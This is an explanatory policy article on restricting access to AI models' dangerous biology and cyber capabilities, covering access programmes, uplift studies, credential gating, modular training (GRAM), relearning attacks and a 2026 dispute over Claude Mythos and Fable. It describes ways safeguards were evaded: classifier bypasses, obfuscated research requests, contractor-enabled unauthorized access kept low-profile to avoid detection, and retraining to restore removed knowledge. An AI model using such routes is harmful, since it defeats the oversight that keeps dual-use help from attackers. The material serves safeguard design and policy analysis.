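A US national laboratory has a model that predicts how epidemics would spread through the American population. The laboratory avoids having to vet users by running the model for them. Government agencies send it a scenario, and its staff run the model and explain the results in briefings. Nobody outside the laboratory needs the skill to operate the model, but the method is slow, and the staff have found few journals willing to publish their results without open access to the model.

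The grading may be the weakest part of the proposal. Scientists have no established way to assign the risk levels, and developers would often grade their own tools. Most journals and many funders expect authors to release tools openly, so a developer who wants to publish has a reason to choose a low level. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer could ignore it.

### Programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

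OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model. Only organisations can apply to either.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for access to the general models. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to their organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted work includes vaccine development, public health, data analysis and supervised teaching.

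The customer also accepts terms that deal with its own staff. These cover:

- a channel for reporting misconduct;
- controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who watches for insider threats.

The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. These conditions are sensible, but the customer attests to them on a form, so they depend heavily on its honesty and diligence.

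GPT-Rosalind has similar conditions for access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), participating organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. OpenAI opened the model to American business customers in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a related scheme that offers selected developers and government partners free access for work on pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

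Anthropic started from a stricter position, releasing Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked most professional biology. In August 2026 the company revised the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The change cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but the classifier still stops dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

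Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a Claude plan for academic and non-profit laboratories. The applicant must be a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) or hold an equivalent post, and can then add the laboratory's researchers. OpenAI's Daybreak Red also lets the organisation decide which of its staff get access. The Claude plan does not lift the limits on biology, and for now Anthropic restricts biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models. It is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to the stronger Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants. Projects that run into the biology classifiers may also qualify for exemptions through Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*.

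None of these published conditions includes a test of individual skill, so a new graduate student at an approved institute could have more access than an experienced biologist who works alone.

### What novices gain

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

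Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, but that difference could still be due to chance.

The researchers combined the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished the whole sequence, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completing it. The trial is stronger evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks.

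Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

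A smaller trial by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Those written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those written with only the internet. Each group had at most about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The two larger trials probably differ so much because they tested different kinds of tasks. A model can answer a written problem, but it cannot hold a pipette or check whether a dish looks wrong. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so both trials may underestimate what a novice could do with one today. Laboratory robots and companies that run experiments for a fee could further reduce the need for practical skill.

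### What skilled users gain

Language models now outscore many specialists on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Anthropic found that Claude also outperformed specialists within their own fields in some cases, but stressed that judging the danger requires studies with people.

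Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their eight problem sets. On three of those four, novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet. This compares helped novices with unhelped experts, so it does not show which group gains more from the models. The models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that getting good answers from a model takes skill and that experts might make better use of the help.

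In January 2024 OpenAI reported on a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models. The trial is therefore weak evidence that experts gain more, but it does not support the common assumption that they gain less.

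More recent figures from the companies suggest that skilled users gain a lot. HLTH (2026), a health industry news and events company, reports that researchers using Anthropic's Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of those scores for predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th for designing new sequences. Users rarely know which attempt is best without testing them, and a trained biologist is better placed to do that. These are the companies' own results, and neither company measured how a novice would have done with the same model.

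### The case for and against a competence condition

A competence requirement excludes novices whom a model would make newly dangerous, but it still admits dangerous experts. It also excludes honest novices who would have used the help well, such as a student or a doctor in a small hospital.

A separate part of Anthropic's risk report covers AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of its model cards, Anthropic also has a second threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources make new weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. Requiring users to show competence might reduce the first risk, but it would do almost nothing about the second, since such a team would easily meet the requirement.

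Describing uplift as a multiple can make novices look more important than they are. Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at a difficult project and an expert has a 10% chance, and a model raises these to 0.4% and 15%. These numbers are invented, but their pattern is plausible.

| | Without the model | With the model | Multiple | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 percentage points |
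| Expert | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 5 percentage points |

The model quadruples the novice's chance of success, but it adds about 17 times as much danger by helping the expert. Excluding novices would therefore remove most of the added danger only if malicious novices outnumbered malicious experts by more than 17 to one. They might well, because most people have no laboratory training. The benefit of excluding novices also depends on how much damage a novice and an expert could each do, and on whether a malicious expert needs the company's permission at all, since she may already work for an approved institute.

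The laboratory trial supports a skill test less strongly than the computer trial does. If most novices fail at the bench even with a model's help, refusing them access prevents little harm. The people who lack only advice can already do the practical work, so they would pass the test. This could change quickly if newer models are much better at teaching practical skills, so another trial with 2026 models would be more useful than further debate.

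### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Some of the people who have worried Anthropic most were professional scientists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of dual-use biological research that could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts.

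In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain regions and tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

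A test of laboratory skill would probably have admitted these people, and so might a check of publications like the one at NTI's level 3. Their location and their false account of the work exposed them. Five cases cannot show that experts are the main danger, because novices may have given up when the classifiers refused them, or asked for things too vague to attract attention. Some of the scientists may have been doing legitimate research and disguised it only because Anthropic does not serve their country.

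### How the United States vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

American law assesses skill and trustworthiness separately for people who work with dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Each laboratory must register, and each person with access needs education, training or experience that the laboratory judges appropriate.

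The FBI separately checks each person for legal bars to access, including serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug use and links to terrorism. Access requires both passing this check and completing the training, so even a highly skilled microbiologist who fails the check is refused. Approval lasts up to three years, after which the FBI checks again.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, show why both checks can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had sent them. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, so no exam would have excluded him, and he had no criminal record that would have barred him.

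In 2012 the government added rules for the most dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1. Laboratories must now assess a person's suitability before giving them access and watch for warning signs afterwards. Staff must also have a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. Insider attacks are so rare that nobody can measure whether these rules have prevented one, but the rules address a danger that checking qualifications cannot.

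OpenAI's biology terms contain a lighter version of the same idea. They call for a named person to watch for insider threats, and for background checks where the customer thinks them appropriate. NTI's framework focuses on whether the applicant is legitimate when she asks for access. Neither includes an FBI check, which would be excessive for a protein-folding tool but might be reasonable for the few institutions that get the strongest models.

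Monitoring users' questions to an AI model would have helped little in the anthrax case, where the FBI believes the attacker already had the skill and the material. It would be more useful against someone who needs the model's help at several stages of a project and has to explain a little more of it each time.

The pathogen rules apply to people with physical access to the pathogens. Scientists who only use an AI model to plan the same research do not need an FBI check, and the model's developer decides whether to stop them. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the five cases, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic blocked them voluntarily and that no law provides a similar safeguard.

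## Building the tiers into the model itself

The American pathogen rules work partly because laboratories also physically lock out people who fail the FBI check. AI tiers often lack an equivalent barrier. The capability reserved for approved users is usually part of the same model that answers everyone else, so the provider has to block it each time an unapproved user sends a request. If the block fails, an attacker can use the capability without applying for access, however carefully the provider checks applicants.

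Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for approved users, are the same underlying model. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. At launch this was Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for blocked biology requests. Someone who gets a request past the classifiers reaches the full model.

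### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but an attacker might too. Refusing fails the researcher, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, while answering may help the attacker, which is under-refusal. Under-refusal is dangerous because a person can split a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary.

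In the proposed system, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a credential to each. The system classifies the model's answer as the model writes it and blocks it unless the account holds the matching credential. Users' claims about themselves in the conversation don't affect the decision. Wybitul gives an example from pathogen biology.

| Risk | Example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
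| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. It would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. The biosafety certificate is closer to a test of competence, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not require of individual biologists.

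The argument is strongest for reducing over-refusal. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Reducing under-refusal has a real drawback, because the provider must start restricting answers it used to give freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Existing classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5%. But nearly all of the affected queries would come from biologists and medical staff, some of whom would face the barrier many times a day.

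### Three ways to enforce a tier

Wybitul's framework needs a way to hold back an answer, and the paper considers three.

A provider can put classifiers around one model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Classifiers are quick to add and adjust. But they have to run fast, so they are often less capable than the model they guard, and an attacker can exploit that gap.

The provider can instead train a separate model for each tier and leave the sensitive material out of the public model's training text, which is called data filtering. Getting around the public model's refusals then achieves little, because the model lacks the knowledge. But each combination of permitted subjects needs its own training run, which is very expensive for the largest models.

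Companies have tried only partial versions of this. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's security capabilities during training, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately, but the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol still has much of the same skill, with refusals limiting access to it.

Wybitul's third option is one model with a removable part for each sensitive subject. In 2025 it was only a theory.

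| | One model behind classifiers | A separate model for each tier | One model with removable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the capability back | A program that must recognise each risky request | The model never trained on the subject | The provider has switched off the part that learned the subject |
| What a user finds behind the refusals | The full capability | Little | Little, if training isolated the subject |
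| Cost of another tier | Low | Another training run | Low, once the parts exist |
| Use by 2026 | Fable 5 | Partial attempts, such as Opus 4.7 | Research models |

### How GRAM confines a subject to one module

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested models of the third kind in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a company that collaborated with Anthropic on the research.

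A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its weights after each error. Normally, training on any text can change any weight, so what the model learns about virology spreads through the whole network and is very hard to remove later. GRAM controls which weights can change during training on each kind of text.

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The rest of the network is the core. In the main test, each module was a tenth as wide as the part of the layer it extended.
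2. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the sensitive subjects.
3. When the model reads virology text, it uses the core and the virology module to make its predictions. The module always learns from the errors. The core learns from only some of them, half in the main test.
4. When the model reads general text, the core learns. One time in five, the training program also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
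5. After training, the provider chooses which modules to leave on for each deployment.

For an input *x* and a single module, the expanded part of a layer outputs core(*x*) + *t* × module(*x*), where *t* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run with four modules gives 16 on/off combinations.

Wybitul imagined modules that would switch on by themselves when a question needed them, which would alert the system to check the user's credentials. With GRAM, the provider instead sets the modules in advance for each customer, so there is no need to detect risky requests.

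### Comparing GRAM with the alternatives

The researchers score each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to predict a subject equally well. If an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and the modified model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did at step 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. With a good method, the ratio is close to 1 on subjects the model keeps and much lower on those the method removes.

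The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. One story began with a boy hearing a whirring sound outside his home. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the "alien encounters" module was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
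|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Separate full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Small add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Later unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered model scored 0.78 even though it had never seen the removed topics, because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing simple English, which the other stories teach. GRAM did about as well as filtering in every column. The last column gives the results after the researchers acted as attackers and briefly trained each model on the removed topics. The unlearned model recovered almost completely.

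In the second, more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

GRAM again roughly matched data filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five, one for each set of permitted subjects the researchers tested.

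They also tried branching, in which a base model is trained on general text and the sensitive subjects are added afterwards. One version makes a full copy of the base model for each subject. It performed well, but the provider has to run every copy, even those that few customers use. The other version trains a small add-on for each subject, known as a LoRA adapter. It used about as many resources as GRAM and performed about as well with one subject switched on. With all four on, the adapters interfered with one another and performance generally fell, while GRAM's virology score held steady. GRAM would therefore be the better choice for a laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity, but its advantage over adapters is much smaller than its saving over filtering.

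The unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions about the unwanted subject. Further training on about half a million tokens from each removed subject mostly reversed the unlearning. GRAM, the adapters and filtering resisted the same attack much better.

GRAM's most interesting result came from a test on a model with 400 million parameters, in which the researchers hid the labels on half of the training text. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled virology as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, probably because once a module has specialised on labelled text, it also learns most of what is in similar unlabelled text. This matters because no company can label everything it trains on. But the researchers hid labels at random, and real labelling mistakes probably cluster in the texts that are hardest to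 classify.

### Scale and the meaning of removal

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes were each run only once. A change in training procedure also inflated GRAM's 5-billion-parameter score on virology when that subject was kept.

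The compute ratio compares a model only with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects. Uplift depends on what a model can do for an attacker, so a very large model with its virology module off might still help more than a small one with every module on. Nobody has tested GRAM at the size of commercial models. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied the method to any Claude product and may never do so. The tests also measured only text prediction, on models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

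How much of a capability a developer removes also depends on how finely it labels the text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material token by token. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The GRAM tests labelled text by its source, so an educational web page about viruses counted as general text and could be used to train the core. The two sets of experiments used different subjects and scoring, but the gap suggests that better labels could matter more than the choice between filtering and modules.

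### Skills that overlap with ordinary knowledge

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Computer security is a hard case because a programmer who understands why a patch works also understands the flaw it repairs. In the 800-million-parameter test, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers on cryptography, networking and operating systems, subjects that ordinary programmers also need to know. Switching it off might make a model less useful to both attackers and the people who run a company's servers. Virology is probably better suited to this approach, since most users never need it.

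A provider can also turn a module partly down by setting *t* between 0 and 1, and the model's performance on the subject changes smoothly. This could create intermediate tiers, but they would be weaker at the whole subject, including the harmless parts, so this method would not produce a tier that can analyse malware but not write it.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divided a model much more finely. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own pattern of neurons. Switching off an article's pattern removed most facts found only in that article and preserved those that other articles shared. This suits a publisher who wants its work removed, but it is a weakness for removing dangerous knowledge, because facts repeated in several sources would remain after one source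 was removed.

Modules also leave authority and intent unchecked, so a provider would still need monitoring, and probably classifiers, for its approved users.

### Relearning a removed subject

An attacker who can train a model further can teach it the missing subject again. The GRAM test limited the attacker to half a million tokens, about 1% of what each module learned from, but anyone can download far more virology text. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to partly restore the missing knowledge even in filtered models.

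Other experiments have measured how much training it takes to restore removed knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a forerunner of GRAM to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. That model and a strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, while an unlearned model needed 13 million. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of hostile training. In *DETER* (unrelated to the FAA's process), Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model against medical text while it was still learning everything else. It then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as a model that had only been filtered.

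These methods make attacks harder but don't rule them out, and removed capabilities may be easier to restore in specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers later improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities by training it on the missing genomes.

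A customer who can only send requests to a provider's computers can't retrain the model unless the provider offers that service, but she can still paste virology papers into her request and ask the model to reason from them. Roland and colleagues reply that the provider can watch for this, and that working from pasted papers takes more computing power than using what the model already knows. The first point is sound, but it makes protection depend on monitoring again. The second will matter less as models get better at learning from what users give them.

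### Tiers for models that anyone can download

Removable parts might also help with open-weight models, whose users can strip out any classifier. A company could delete the virology module before publishing the model and keep a complete version for approved users on its own computers.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the whole model and giving approved users a secret key. The key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights, which unlocks a second set of abilities. The researchers trained two small models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters. With the key, the smaller one recalled all 400 invented biographies it had learned, and without the key it recalled none. The larger one learned Spanish only in its keyed form.

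This would let a hospital or laboratory run the restricted version on its own machines without sending confidential data to a provider. But the provider could no longer monitor use or withdraw access. If one approved user leaked the whole key, it would work on every copy already downloaded.

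## Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026: an intrusion and a government order

In April 2026, people Anthropic had not approved reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, which it had reserved for Project Glasswing. In June, the US government restricted the next version, Mythos 5, and its public counterpart, Fable 5, and everyone, including Anthropic's approved customers, lost access. Testing users' skill would not have prevented either event.

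### An intrusion through a contractor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The article, published two weeks after the announcement, relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account, so the access itself is fairly well established.

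One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data breach at another company.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* notes that the company had not confirmed how widely or for how long the group used the model, or whether it found any vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but the published accounts contain no other evidence for this.

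The source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for security work, reportedly to avoid detection. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group described its motive as curiosity. Monitoring that looks for attacks will probably miss an unauthorized user who asks harmless questions. Anthropic's statement suggests the company learned of the group from the press, though it may have known earlier.

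The Next Web calls the incident a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but that does not help if a firm that evaluates the model lets someone else in. A skill test would not have helped either, since a professional AI model evaluator could probably pass one. A provider would do better to hold its contractors to the rules Anthropic now sets for red teams, such as phishing-resistant login and company-controlled devices.

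The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said thousands of people across the approved companies could probably use the model and that a leak "was bound to happen". Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is about 95%. With 75 people, Anthropic's later limit for Red Team Access, it is about 7%. But that limit applies to each organisation, so 40 full teams would bring the total back to 3,000.

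### What the June order required

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called the next afternoon and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

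The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered people in the United States, including Anthropic employees, who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as sending it to their home country.

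Anthropic took both models offline for all customers that night. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The difficulty is easy to understand for Fable, a public product. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, but Anthropic had approved organisations, not each of their employees, so an approved American bank might have had a French engineer using the model. Checking identity documents might not have solved the problem quickly, since an ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship.

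Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone can be trusted with a model. The order barred British and Japanese defenders, and an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by citizenship.

### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

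*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the problem (*They screwed us*, 2026).

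The best argument for the government's position is that a bypass for most of Fable's classifiers would effectively give the public Mythos, so Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users would no longer protect anyone. Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous to release widely and expected someone to eventually find such a bypass.

Amazon's method does not seem to have been one. It got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked questions that any defender might ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a wholly independent judge, but no published evidence contradicts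 her on this point.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Even so, a small bypass is only weak evidence that a larger one is close. The government could reasonably have asked for a quick fix and more testing before it cut off every foreign user.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The total later approached 150. The signatories argued that:

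- the order took a useful tool from defenders, who need to find flaws in old and new code before attackers do;
- other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could do what had alarmed officials;
- Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

They also asked for AI rules based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process and no stricter than public safety requires. They wanted companies to have "appropriate time" to fix problems (Defense One, 2026), whereas Anthropic had been given 90 minutes.

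The letter's weakest claim was that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. If the models are not unusual, there is less reason to restrict Mythos to vetted users. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos because Project Glasswing was so exclusive.

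Stamos argued more carefully in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that Fable could demonstrate a vulnerability, but only the Mythos models could turn the demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. That difference would justify keeping Mythos restricted and Fable public, as Anthropic had been doing.

### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, judged the company's first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Access then returned in stages.

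| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government clears a list of US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US organisations approved by the government |

The list of 26 June covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Under the exemption, an employee's nationality mattered less than whether the government had approved the employer.

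Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes the decision to keep Fable offline for 18 days harder to justify.

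Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials early access to models that advance security-relevant abilities, and to the safeguards around them;
- report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

These mostly give officials a larger role before release, when they can test a model without cutting off people who already depend on it. None involves checking users' nationality or skill.

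Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging bypasses. The scale is based on how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first two. Anthropic would benefit from a scale that made its own problems look small, but an agreed threshold would have been better than the government deciding in an afternoon.

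### Whether this is licensing

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before Commerce's letter. The order set up a voluntary framework under which developers may ask the government to assess a model, give the government up to 30 days of early access and work with it to choose trusted partners, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

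Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, cites the Anthropic order and the later limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. The company could release it widely in July, after the administration approved. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

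Both descriptions are partly right. The executive order does not require developers to get a licence, and OpenAI agreed to a request. But Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence for foreign users, and Lutnick later said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in one evening has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. "Licensing in effect" is therefore a fair description of the practice in June and July, though it had no published conditions or deadlines. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it.

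The legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's code or weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had seen a need in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

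### Who should decide who gets access

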